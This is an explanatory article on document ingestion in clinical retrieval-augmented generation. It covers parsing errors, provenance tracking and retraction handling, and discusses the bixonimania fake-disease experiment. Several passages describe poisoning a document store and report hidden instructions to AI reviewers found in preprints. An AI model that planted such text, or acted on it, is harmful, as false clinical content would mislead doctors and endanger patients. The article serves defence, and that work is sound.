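# Document ingestion in clinical retrieval-augmented generation: poisoned documents, failed ingestion and incomplete stores

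## How documents enter a clinical retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages from a document store and adds them to a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. The model then uses the passages to answer a question. In medicine, the store usually holds clinical guidelines, drug information, research papers or patients' records. Doctors use these systems to look up treatments, summarise long patient histories and draft notes.

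A clinical retrieval system's answers depend heavily on the documents in its store. Those documents go through several processing steps, together called ingestion, before a search can find them. During ingestion, a document can go missing, lose part of its meaning or bring false content into the store, and the model will usually still produce a fluent answer.

### Why a model needs outside documents

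A language model learns from text collected up to a cut-off date, which is later for newer models. Its knowledge then stays fixed until the developer trains it again, while new drug approvals, safety warnings and revised guidelines keep appearing. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on questions drawn from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight relied on outdated knowledge to some degree.

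*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on questions that name a year, models' accuracy on superseded guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. This is nearly the reverse of the other test's result, which could be read as showing that models remember old medicine better than new. The two tests differ in design, and both results can hold. Together they suggest that a model's memory (what it knows from training, without any retrieved text) is not reliably tied to any date, so a clinician cannot tell which year's advice an unaided answer reflects.

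With RAG, a hospital can replace a guideline in the store without changing the model. The system can also show which passage it used, which matters because clinicians expect to check their sources. And it can use material that was never available for training, such as a hospital's own protocols or this morning's blood results.

Supplying the right document does not guarantee the right answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the updated guideline text and checked whether each answer recognised the revision and whether it applied the revision in full. All the models recognised revisions more often than they fully applied them, and the gap was 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of responses and fully applied it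 in 58.5%. Faults in the document store add to these errors.

### Reference knowledge and patient records

Clinical retrieval systems draw on a store of reference knowledge, a store of patient records, or both. Reference knowledge includes guidelines, drug labels and medical literature, and is the same for every patient. Patient records include notes, laboratory results, imaging reports and scanned letters from other hospitals.

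ClinicalKey AI, made by the publisher Elsevier, belongs to the reference kind. In *Meet the all-new ClinicalKey AI, with expanded full-text content and upgraded features*, Elsevier describes a RAG system that searches society guidelines, journals, textbooks and drug information, refreshed daily. Many clinicians assume that the company trained a model on this content. Rhett Alden, the chief technology officer of Elsevier Health Markets, told TechTarget that it had not: the system retrieves from the content when a question arrives. The product's entry in a public registry, CHAI's *ClinicalKey AI*, adds two limits. The system has no access to patient records, and its answers may miss recent literature that the index does not yet contain. (CHAI is the Coalition for Health AI, of which Elsevier is a member.)

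UpToDate Expert AI, from Wolters Kluwer, works similarly, using the company's own reference articles. According to Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, it is instructed to use only UpToDate content and designed to avoid answering when its search finds nothing relevant. In its own check of 15,681 claims in the system's answers, the company found 608, or 3.9%, that may have come from the model's memory. The test has a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%, so the true figure could be much lower.

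The amount of text that systems built on patient records can handle has grown quickly. An early summarising tool at UC San Diego Health, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, could handle 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined, so it worked from a selection of notes. With Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, users choose data sources and a time range, and the software loads that part of the record into the model's prompt. If the selection is too long for the model, the software divides it and processes the pieces in parallel, according to Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports that records can run to twenty million tokens and that the system had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. Unlike ordinary RAG, this design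 does not rank passages and keep only the best few. It still has to fetch and convert the record, however, and anything lost in those steps does not reach the model.

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels combine both kinds of store in one assistant, which Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, describe in unusual detail. For each question the software gathers:

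- basic facts such as allergies and medications, through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data;
- up to 20 of the hospital's own clinical documents, to a limit of 50,000 characters;
- the 10 most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from a regional network;
- where needed, internal guidelines and a subset of PubMed, the database of biomedical literature.

Over five months in 2025, 1,028 people used it.

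The two kinds of store are filled at different times, which matters for safety. A publisher or hospital normally fills a reference store in advance and uses it for everyone, so one bad document can reach every user until someone fixes it. A record system may instead gather a patient's documents anew for each question. A temporary network failure then affects one answer, while a badly written filter or conversion rule affects every patient whose record contains the type of document it mishandles.

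### The steps of ingestion

In an invented example, a hospital loads 10,000 guideline documents into a new reference store in 100 batches of 100, sorted by specialty. One batch holds all 100 documents on dosing in kidney disease. Once the system is in use, a clinician will ask it for the dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient in kidney failure. The kidneys clear many anticoagulants from the body, so the ordinary dose may be dangerous for this patient.

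The hospital's software begins by fetching the documents, that is, copying them from wherever they are kept: a publisher's website, a shared folder, a records system. At this point it should also note each document's title, version, date and origin. John Snow Labs' *The Data Engineering of RAG* gives the reason. A current guideline and the one it replaced describe the same condition in similar words, so a search by meaning alone cannot tell them apart. (John Snow Labs sells software for preparing such documents, but the point does not depend on its products.)

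Parsing then turns each file into text that a program can handle. Web pages and structured records are fairly easy to parse. A PDF mostly records where characters sit on a page, so software has to work out which words form a sentence and which numbers belong to which column. A scanned letter is an image, and character-recognition software has to extract its text. Saint-Luc's internal guidelines are mostly complex PDF and Word files in French, and Griot and colleagues report that the standard extraction tool did not capture their many tables and images. They regarded this collection as incomplete and secondary in clinical practice, so they did not tune the tool further. The same loss would be far more serious in a store of dosing guidelines, because doses often appear in tables.

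The software then splits the text into chunks, the passages that the system indexes and retrieves. Saint-Luc cuts its PubMed articles at the main headings and subheadings; other systems cut after a fixed number of words. A long chunk mixes several subjects, which makes it harder to match to a precise question, but a short chunk may contain a dose without the sentence that limits it to patients with healthy kidneys.

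A separate embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Chunks on "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, should have similar embeddings. This works unevenly for clinical vocabulary, and some developers map synonyms to standard medical codes first. The same model must later embed the questions, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

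Finally, the software writes the chunks and their embeddings to the index, the data structure used to find the chunks whose embeddings are closest to a question's. It usually writes many chunks at a time, which is why the invented hospital works in batches. A chunk can be retrieved only after its write succeeds, even if the original file is saved on the hospital's disk.

### How retrieval ranks the chunks

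When a question arrives, the system embeds it and compares the result with the embeddings in the index. The usual measure, as Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, note, is cosine similarity. For a question embedding *q* and a chunk embedding *d*, each with *n* numbers, it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}$$

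The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is treated as an arrow in space, so the value depends only on the arrows' directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with asthma can take a beta blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, and that the question's embedding is (2, 2, 1), with length 3. The index holds four chunks:

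| Chunk | Embedding | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta blockers in asthma | (4, 7, 4) | 9 | 26 ÷ 27 = 0.96 |
| Beta blockers in heart failure | (8, 1, 4) | 9 | 22 ÷ 27 = 0.81 |
| Inhalers for asthma | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 |
| Dressing a leg ulcer | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

For the top row, the sum is 2×4 + 2×7 + 1×4 = 26, and the product of the two lengths is 27. The system passes the *k* highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, to the model. With *k* = 2, the model receives the chunk on asthma and the chunk on heart failure and writes its answer from both.

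The heart-failure chunk covers the right drug but the wrong disease. It is retrieved because a plain top-k search always returns *k* chunks if the index holds that many. If the asthma chunk were missing from the index, the same search would return the heart-failure and inhaler chunks without an error message. A developer can set a minimum score, but a score of 0.81 would pass many reasonable thresholds.

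A passage's similarity to a question is only a rough guide to its usefulness. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 medical questions. About 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell by 6% when it used the retrieved passages. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one may be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but it would not change the relevance figures, which depend on the search and the collection. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before searching improved results on several tests.

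The 31% is also hard to interpret for anyone responsible for a document store, because it does not show whether the collection lacked a useful passage or the search failed to find one, and a user sees the same thing in either case.

### Missing, damaged and deliberately false documents

A missing document is one that should be in the store but that no search can find. The whole document may be absent, or only some of its chunks. An outdated guideline usually involves the same fault, because the old text is intact and genuine but the store lacks the current version.

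A damaged document can be retrieved, but its content no longer matches the source. For example, a decimal point may be missing, a column of doses may be shifted by one row, or a warning may be separated from the drug it concerns.

A poisoned document is one that somebody deliberately wrote or altered to make the system give wrong answers when it retrieves it. A document damaged by accident may give the model identical text, such as a dose ten times too high. Intent still matters because accidental errors are random, whereas an attacker can choose the drug, write the passage to rank highly for the expected question and make it look like an ordinary guideline.

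The faults also need different checks. Checking the store against a list of what it should hold will reveal missing documents, and comparing stored copies with the originals will reveal damaged ones. Neither check helps much if the original is false, because the store may hold a perfect copy of it. Those cases call for checking where the document came from and who changed it.

Each fault can arise at more than one step.

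| Step | Missing | Damaged | Deliberately false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A source is offline, or a filter excludes the file | The download breaks off halfway | A trusted source supplies an attacker's document |
| Parse | A scanned page yields no text | A table loses its column headings | Text hidden from human readers enters with the rest |
| Split | A length limit drops the last pages | A dose and its exception part company | An attacker words a passage to stand alone as a chunk |
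| Embed | A request fails and a chunk gets no embedding | A chunk receives another chunk's embedding | An attacker words a passage to lie close to a likely question |
| Write | The index rejects part of a batch | A chunk is stored under the wrong title | Someone with write access inserts or changes a chunk |

Such a fault can go unnoticed in a working system, as it did at Saint-Luc. During the pilot, a doctor wrote in a comment that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but not pathology. The hospital's FHIR implementation had not indexed pathology results correctly, and the assistant had gone on producing summaries without them. The fault came to light because the doctor knew what should have been there and reported the gap. Users rated only 47 of 815 replies in the pilot, and fewer than 1% once the whole hospital had access.

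## Choosing sources and controlling who can add to the store

Text can enter a clinical document store by several routes, and different people control each one. To keep false documents out, a hospital has to know who can add text through each route it uses, and what an outsider would need in order to do the same. Literature feeds often include preprints, papers that authors post online before other researchers review them.

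| Route | Who can normally add text | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Curated guideline uploads | Named staff with upload rights | A staff login, or a false file in a place from which staff download |
| Literature feeds and preprints | Any author whom a journal or preprint server accepts | A manuscript that passes the journal's review or the server's lighter check |
| Live web search | Anyone who can publish a web page | A blog account and a page that ranks well for the question |
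| Records from other hospitals | Staff and software at every connected hospital | A login at one of those hospitals, or a forged letter that a clerk scans |
| Patient-supplied files | Patients and the people who help them | A patient account, or a patient willing to pass on a file |
| AI-written notes | Drafting software, with a clinician's signature | Words that the software hears or reads, and a clinician who misses the error |

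An outsider can use most of these routes without breaking into anything. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a store of chest X-rays and their reports. They assumed the attacker had no direct access to the store and could only submit material through the periodic updates that such stores accept from users or automated feeds. That assumption fits any store that loads a feed without review, although the simulation does not show that any particular hospital is exposed.

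Live web search has the weakest barrier of the six, and a false web page, like a false document in a reference store, can reach every user.

Authors can add text that human readers cannot see. In July 2025, Lin found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but none on the medical server medRxiv (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2026).

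### AI-written notes that return as sources

Some hospitals now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the record. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that such drafts may leave out relevant negatives (symptoms the patient does not have), add unsupported details or confuse the order of events. The paper does not measure how often these errors occur.

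A retrieval system can turn one such error into several. Suppose a patient mentions that her mother had a stroke, but the draft records that the patient had one, and the clinician signs it. A month later, the retrieval system finds the note and puts "previous stroke" into a summary, which another doctor pastes into a referral letter. The record now holds three documents that agree, all based on one mistake. Systems that favour recent documents make this more likely. The assistant at Saint-Luc, for example, takes only the latest letters and reports from its regional network, so a new summary can displace the older original.

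Labelling AI-drafted notes with the software that drafted them and the documents it used is safer than excluding them all, because they are the only account of many consultations. The system can then rank an original laboratory result or imaging report above a later summary of it, and a reader can see that two notes share an origin. The system's own answers should stay out of the store unless a clinician has checked and signed them.

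### The bixonimania experiment

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania and described it online. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. She lectures on how developers build language models, and she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted an example students could follow from a first loose mention to a chatbot's diagnosis. She consulted doctors and patients to keep the risk of harm low.

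Her team published two blog posts and then two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Preprints.org received the first preprint, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues' *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second, Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues' *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May, two days after submission. None of these authors exists, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

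Reading the preprints in full would have revealed many warning signs. The suffix "-mania" is used for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* includes the words "this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements include thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy for her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the paper lists funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The second preprint describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" with Fitzpatrick skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

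However, neither abstract contains an admission that the work is invented. The first preprint's abstract describes a rare disorder that affects 1 in 90,000 people, and its introduction continues in the same tone. A search could return either passage without the sentences that reveal the hoax, and a store that holds only abstracts would not contain those sentences at all.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Smithsonian magazine takes these examples from a news feature in *Nature*. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* adds that Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and that the answer engine Perplexity gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, the figure in the first preprint.

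The chatbot's answer depended on how the question was worded. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. A question that contains the invented word can match only documents about the invented disease, but a question about pink eyelids also matches many genuine documents, which the fakes have to outrank. An attacker who wanted to change the advice on a well-known drug would also have to outrank genuine documents, which is harder than planting an invented term.

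Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The dates suggest that live web search also played a part. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, when neither preprint was online. If that date is right, the blog posts alone were enough to produce the answer, which came within weeks of them, faster than developers usually train and release a model. The distinction matters because a hospital can switch off web search but cannot remove a false disease from a trained model.

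The disease then entered the peer-reviewed literature in November 2024, when the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India. One sentence in the paper's discussion presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light. Some news accounts mention several citing papers, but this is the only one they identify. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, though she gives no before-and-after comparison.

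Answers had changed by the spring of 2026. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up or fringe, while Perplexity still described it as an emerging disease. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Google attributed the earlier answers to older models and that OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information. The hoax had become international news by then, so the changed answers are weak evidence that newer systems would catch a hoax nobody had exposed.

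A few blog posts and preprints, written without special access to any system, put a false diagnosis into the answers of widely used chatbots. This clearly shows the risk of open sources, but it is much weaker evidence about curated clinical stores. The chatbots were general products, and a store that accepts only named societies' guidelines would have had no reason to admit a blog post or a preprint. A store that accepts any peer-reviewed article could have admitted the paper by Banchhor and colleagues, along with its false sentence.

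### Retracted papers and superseded guidelines

A document can also become unsuitable after it enters the store. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to Hindustan Times, it did so only after *Nature* had contacted the journal. The notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The editors no longer had confidence in the work, and the authors disagreed with the retraction. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. Its page, now headed *Withdrawn* and listing Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as authors, gives fabricated content as the reason.

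Journals have also published case studies of invented patients. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a journal retracted six case studies after the site covered them. One author, Basalilah, admitted that a case of ectopia cordis (a heart outside its normal position) was not real, but defended the other five.

A retraction does not change copies that already exist. A store that loaded the *Cureus* article in 2025 still holds the text as first published, with no warning. Loading the retraction notice as an extra document would help little. The notice consists of a title and three sentences about references and the authors' objection, so a question about blue light and eyelids is likely to retrieve the original discussion but not the notice.

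The software should therefore treat a retraction as an instruction to remove something. The PubMed entry for Aldosari's *Retraction* (2024), a notice about an unrelated case report, shows how this can work. PubMed labels the entry "Retraction Notice", and its abstract contains the DOI of the withdrawn article. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication.) A store can use such entries as follows:

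1. At regular intervals, the software fetches new retraction notices.
2. It reads the withdrawn article's DOI from each notice. The notice has a different DOI of its own, so matching on that one would find nothing.
3. It looks for the withdrawn article's DOI among the documents in the store.
4. It moves any match, with all its chunks, to quarantine, a holding area that retrieval cannot reach.
5. It lists the stored documents that cite the article, so that a reviewer can check whether they repeat the faulty claim.

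Software that checks the store for withdrawn papers also has to revisit the page of each preprint. The server marked the bixonimania withdrawal on the preprint's own page, so software that relies only on PubMed notices may miss it.

Superseded guidelines are harder to catch, because the publisher may never issue a notice that a program can read. Suppose a kidney society publishes version 4 of its anticoagulant dosing guideline under a new file name. The hospital's software may add it alongside version 3, and a search may then return both. The person who uploads the new version should have to state which document it replaces, and the software should stop retrieving the old one once the new one is searchable. The hospital still needs an archived copy of the old version to investigate past answers.

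Some updates replace only part of a guideline. An amendment may change a single dose, or a drug regulator may issue a warning before the society that wrote the guideline has revised it. Withdrawing the whole guideline would remove sound advice, but leaving it unchanged would keep the old dose in the store. If the publisher offers a complete amended text, the hospital should load that. Otherwise, a reviewer has to attach the change to every affected passage so that the system cannot retrieve the old dose without the correction.

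### Choosing the admission rules

A closed list of sources reduces the number of people who can add text, and staff can investigate each publisher once instead of judging every page that a search returns. But it covers less, so a doctor treating a rare disease may find nothing, and new research is missing until somebody loads it. Open search finds that material but also lets anyone with a website add text. A waiting period for new papers would have kept out the *Cureus* article only if it had lasted more than sixteen months. A closed list is the better choice for doses and contraindications. Open search can still suggest documents if a reviewer reads them before they enter the store.

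Hospitals also have to decide how to confirm that a file is the one its publisher issued. The simplest way is to trust a file if it came from the right website over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects the file in transit, but it does not help if an attacker has already replaced the file on the publisher's server. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal the replacement, because changing even one character produces a different code. The publisher must list the correct hash somewhere that the attacker cannot also change. A digital signature avoids the need for such a listing, because the publisher creates it with a secret key and anyone can check it with a public one.

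Signatures only work if publishers sign their files, so a hospital that required them might have to reject good sources. A hospital can compute a hash of each file at admission without outside help, and use it to detect later changes to its own copy. Neither method tests whether the content is true, so a bixonimania preprint would pass both.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. If each overlooks one false document in ten and their errors are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. In practice, they will often miss the same documents, because both may trust the same journal and the second may read less carefully after seeing the first's approval. At five minutes a document, one review of the invented hospital's 10,000 guidelines takes about 833 hours. Reviewing everything twice doubles that, but a second review of just the 100 kidney-dosing documents adds only about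 eight hours.

Involving two people also protects against a stolen login or a dishonest employee, because neither is enough to add a document if the software prevents the same account from submitting and approving it. This works even when the second reviewer has no special knowledge of the subject, as long as they confirm that the document came from the stated source.

Automatic expiry removes a document on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so a forgotten guideline cannot stay in the store indefinitely. But if a kidney guideline expires while its reviewer is on leave, the next search may return a general dosing guideline instead, without any error message. Manual withdrawal avoids such gaps and can happen within hours of a warning, but it depends on somebody hearing about the problem. The two methods work best together. A document's owner should receive a reminder well before the review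 date, and a retraction or safety warning should trigger immediate withdrawal. If a document expires, users should see that the store no longer has current guidance on that subject.

### Minimum provenance fields

Applying these rules requires a record of each document's provenance, meaning where it came from, who changed it and when. The fields below are a reasonable minimum. If an entry is missing, the document should stay in quarantine until someone supplies that entry. The examples describe the invented kidney guideline.

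| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A DOI or the society's document number | Matches retractions and updates to the stored copy |
| Title, issuing body and version | Anticoagulant dosing in kidney disease, kidney society, version 4 | Separates current from earlier versions |
| Publication and review dates | 2 March 2026; review by 2 March 2027 | Shows the document's age and triggers a review |
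| Origin, route and time of download | Society's website, staff download, 5 March 2026 | Shows who could have altered the file |
| Hash of the original file | A code computed at download | Reveals later changes |
| Document type and review status | Guideline, approved by the society | Separates guidelines from preprints and clinical notes |
| Scope | Adults with kidney disease; for a record, the patient's identifier | Keeps the text away from patients to whom it does not apply |
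| Submitter and approver | A pharmacist and a kidney specialist, with dates | Shows who is responsible |
| Document it replaces | Version 3 | Identifies what the software must remove |
| Use of AI | None; for an AI draft, the software, its version and its source documents | Prevents a repeated error from looking like independent confirmation |

The software also has to copy the document's identifier onto every chunk. Otherwise staff may remove a retracted paper from the document list while its passages remain in the index, where a search can still find them.

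## Parsing and splitting records without changing their meaning

Software can change a document's meaning when converting it to text, even if the document passed every admission check. Checking the file's hash will not detect the change, because the original file is intact.

### How software extracts text

Software that extracts text from a PDF may miss the gap between two columns, read straight across the page, and join half of one sentence to half of another. It may also misread characters, because a PDF exported from a word processor stores each one as a code whose meaning depends on the font. In the Symbol font, which many older documents use for Greek letters, the code for "m" displays as "µ". A program that ignores the font will turn 50 µg (micrograms) of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, into 50 mg, a thousand times the dose.

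A scanned page has no such codes, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR). Some OCR tools first locate the columns, tables and headings, then read each region. Others use a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to transcribe the whole page at once. If the print is illegible, the model may output plausible but incorrect text, which is harder to notice than a garbled word. It can also reach its output limit before the end of a long page.

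Laboratory and record systems exchange structured messages, which need no character recognition. In HL7 version 2, a format that many hospitals still use, an item's position in the line determines its meaning:

`OBX|1|NM|Potassium||6.1|mmol/L|3.5-5.3|H|||F`

The fifth field after the label OBX holds the result, the sixth its unit and the eleventh its status, here F for final. The fourth field is empty, and software that skips it will shift every later field one place and read the unit as the result.

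FHIR gives each field a name, which prevents that error, but some FHIR fields reverse the meaning of others. A medication request with "doNotPerform" set to true is an instruction not to give the drug. A condition with the verification status "refuted" is a diagnosis that doctors have ruled out. A converter that copies only the name of the drug or disease will reverse the meaning of both records.

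| Fault | Possible cause | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | The software misses a faint decimal point | Apixaban 2.5 mg, an anticoagulant dose, becomes 25 mg |
| Lost negation | A word disappears at a line break | "Metformin is not suitable in severe kidney disease" loses "not" |
| Shifted column | An extra blank cell pushes a row to the right | Under normal, reduced and very poor kidney function, "20 mg, 10 mg, avoid" becomes "blank, 20 mg, 10 mg" |
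| Missing sidebar | The software takes a boxed note for decoration | An epilepsy guideline loses its warning about valproate in pregnancy |
| Output cut off | The model reaches its output limit | A discharge letter loses its last line, which records a penicillin allergy |
| Broken encoding | The program ignores the Symbol font | A platelet threshold of "≤ 50" becomes "£ 50" |

### How extraction errors affect answers

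*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, which the researchers describe as the first benchmark of how OCR errors affect RAG. They collected 8,561 pages from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks but not medicine, and had annotators correct a transcription of each page. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the corrected text, and 8,498 of them passed the team's checks. The researchers put the same questions to RAG systems that used either the corrected text or the output of an OCR tool.

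They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The average was 36.1 with the correct text and 31.1 with the best OCR tool, a relative loss of 14%. Both scores are low, partly because the systems used small language models and retrieved only two chunks. The relative loss is therefore more informative than either score, though it may differ for stronger models and for medical documents.

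The team also deliberately damaged the text. When content errors affected more than 60% of the questions, the performance of most search methods and models fell by nearly half. Formatting differences, such as extra spaces or another way of coding a table, did less harm. The number of character errors did not reliably predict the harm. The tool MinerU made fewer character errors than Marker, but its text gave worse search results.

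*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch between OCR accuracy and answer accuracy. The study tested ten OCR tools on 570 documents, about 8% of them from healthcare, chosen mainly because they were difficult to process. In documents where underlining, colour or crossing-out carries meaning, average OCR accuracy was 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were correct. In one contract, somebody had crossed out a 90-day deadline and written 60 days. The OCR text kept both numbers without the crossing-out, and the model's answer described the conflict as a drafting error. A paper drug chart with a crossed-out dose would cause the same problem.

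The researchers wrote this group's questions by hand to ask about such formatting, so accuracy would probably fall less on ordinary questions. With one tool, the search found 11 percentage points less of the needed evidence than with perfect text, but answer accuracy fell by 41 points. The system often retrieved the right passage, but the passage had already lost the information needed to answer the question.

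On pages with watermarks, by contrast, answers were more accurate (90.2%) than the OCR text (80.5%), because the model could work out damaged words from their context. Context helps with a misspelt disease name but much less with a dose, because the surrounding sentence rarely shows whether the original number was 2.5 or 25.

Newer tools still make these errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages that includes medical records. Language models generated the pages as web code, so the correct text is known. Each page comes in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a real photograph, photocopy or compressed screenshot. Across 58 models, scores averaged 3.34 points out of 100 lower on the degraded version than on the clean one, and 11.61 points lower on the real one. The best model averaged 79.69 across the three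 versions. The score gives mathematical formulas as much weight as text or tables, so it may understate how well a tool would read an ordinary clinic letter. Many hospital scans would be harder to read because they contain handwriting, which is rare in the set.

The individual errors are more useful to a hospital than the average. HunyuanOCR omitted the $3,845.00 total from a table of charges in a medical bill. GLM-OCR changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370 but correctly copied the amount written out in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a growth figure of +11% as 112% on the degraded image, although it read the clean and real versions of the same page correctly.

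### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a tool misreads one number in 1,000, and a dosing handbook contains 400 numbers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-0.999^{400}\approx 0.33$$

So a tool that reads 99.9% of numbers correctly will misread at least one number in about a third of such handbooks. If each of the invented hospital's 100 kidney-dosing documents contained 400 numbers, the store would hold about 40 wrong ones. To keep the chance of any error in a handbook to 1%, the tool could misread only about one number in 40,000. Real errors tend to cluster on poor scans, so fewer documents would contain errors, but those documents would contain more of them.

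Such errors barely change ordinary accuracy scores. One wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters leaves character accuracy at 99.97%, whether the digit is in a dose or a page number.

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, designed a score that depends on the consequences of an error. They class an error as critical if it can mislead a reader. Examples are a reversed negation, a wrong digit, output that stops early and a unit changed from mg/L to g/L. One critical error should cost an otherwise correct page at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. An error that leaves a visible gap should cost at least 5, and a harmless difference, such as 1250 for 1,250, should cost nothing. For most types of content, the score for a page is

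$$S=\min(m,c)$$

where *m* measures how much of the content the tool recovered and *c* is a cap that falls with each serious error. A tool cannot make up for a wrong dose by copying the rest of the page well. On one page, Mistral's OCR tool invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave its output 98.6, the same as a correct extraction, but ParseBench-2 gave the two outputs 58.7 and 100.

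LlamaParse had the highest overall score across 4,317 pages, 90.1, and the best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, and they chose the penalties themselves, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The overall score is also an average, so a 90 could come from one critical error on every page, or from one unusable page in ten with the rest perfect.

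A hospital would also need to change some of the penalties, which the benchmark allows. Doulcet and colleagues class a dropped heading as less than critical, but a dosing handbook that loses the heading "Children under 12" could cause serious harm. They don't grade the flattening of a table into separate lines because its importance depends on the use. Flattening a table of doses by kidney function removes the link between each dose and the patients it is for.

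### Splitting without separating a dose from its exception

Correct text can still mislead after the software splits it into chunks. A split can separate a dose from the warning that follows it, or a result from its date. For example, a laboratory report may give its date only at the top of the first page. A chunk from the second page then contains "potassium 6.1" with no date, and the model may present last year's result as today's.

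Fixed-length splitting cuts the text after a set number of tokens, wherever that falls. Overlapping chunks repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes chunks of 256 tokens with an overlap of 64. Any passage of up to 64 tokens then appears whole in at least one chunk, but there are about a third more chunks than without overlap. A warning 100 tokens after the dose may still end up in a different chunk. The same paper describes a method that searches short chunks but gives the model the longer passage around the match, which is more likely to include a nearby exception.

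Section-based splitting follows the document's headings and paragraphs, so a dose and its exceptions usually stay together. But sections vary in length, and many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. If a section is too long, the software may embed the beginning and ignore the rest without reporting an error.

*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) measured how cutting texts off affects search for clinical questions that guidelines do not cover. One search model ranked 35.2% of the relevant texts first when every text was cut off at 512 tokens, and 64.3% when the texts were split into overlapping chunks instead.

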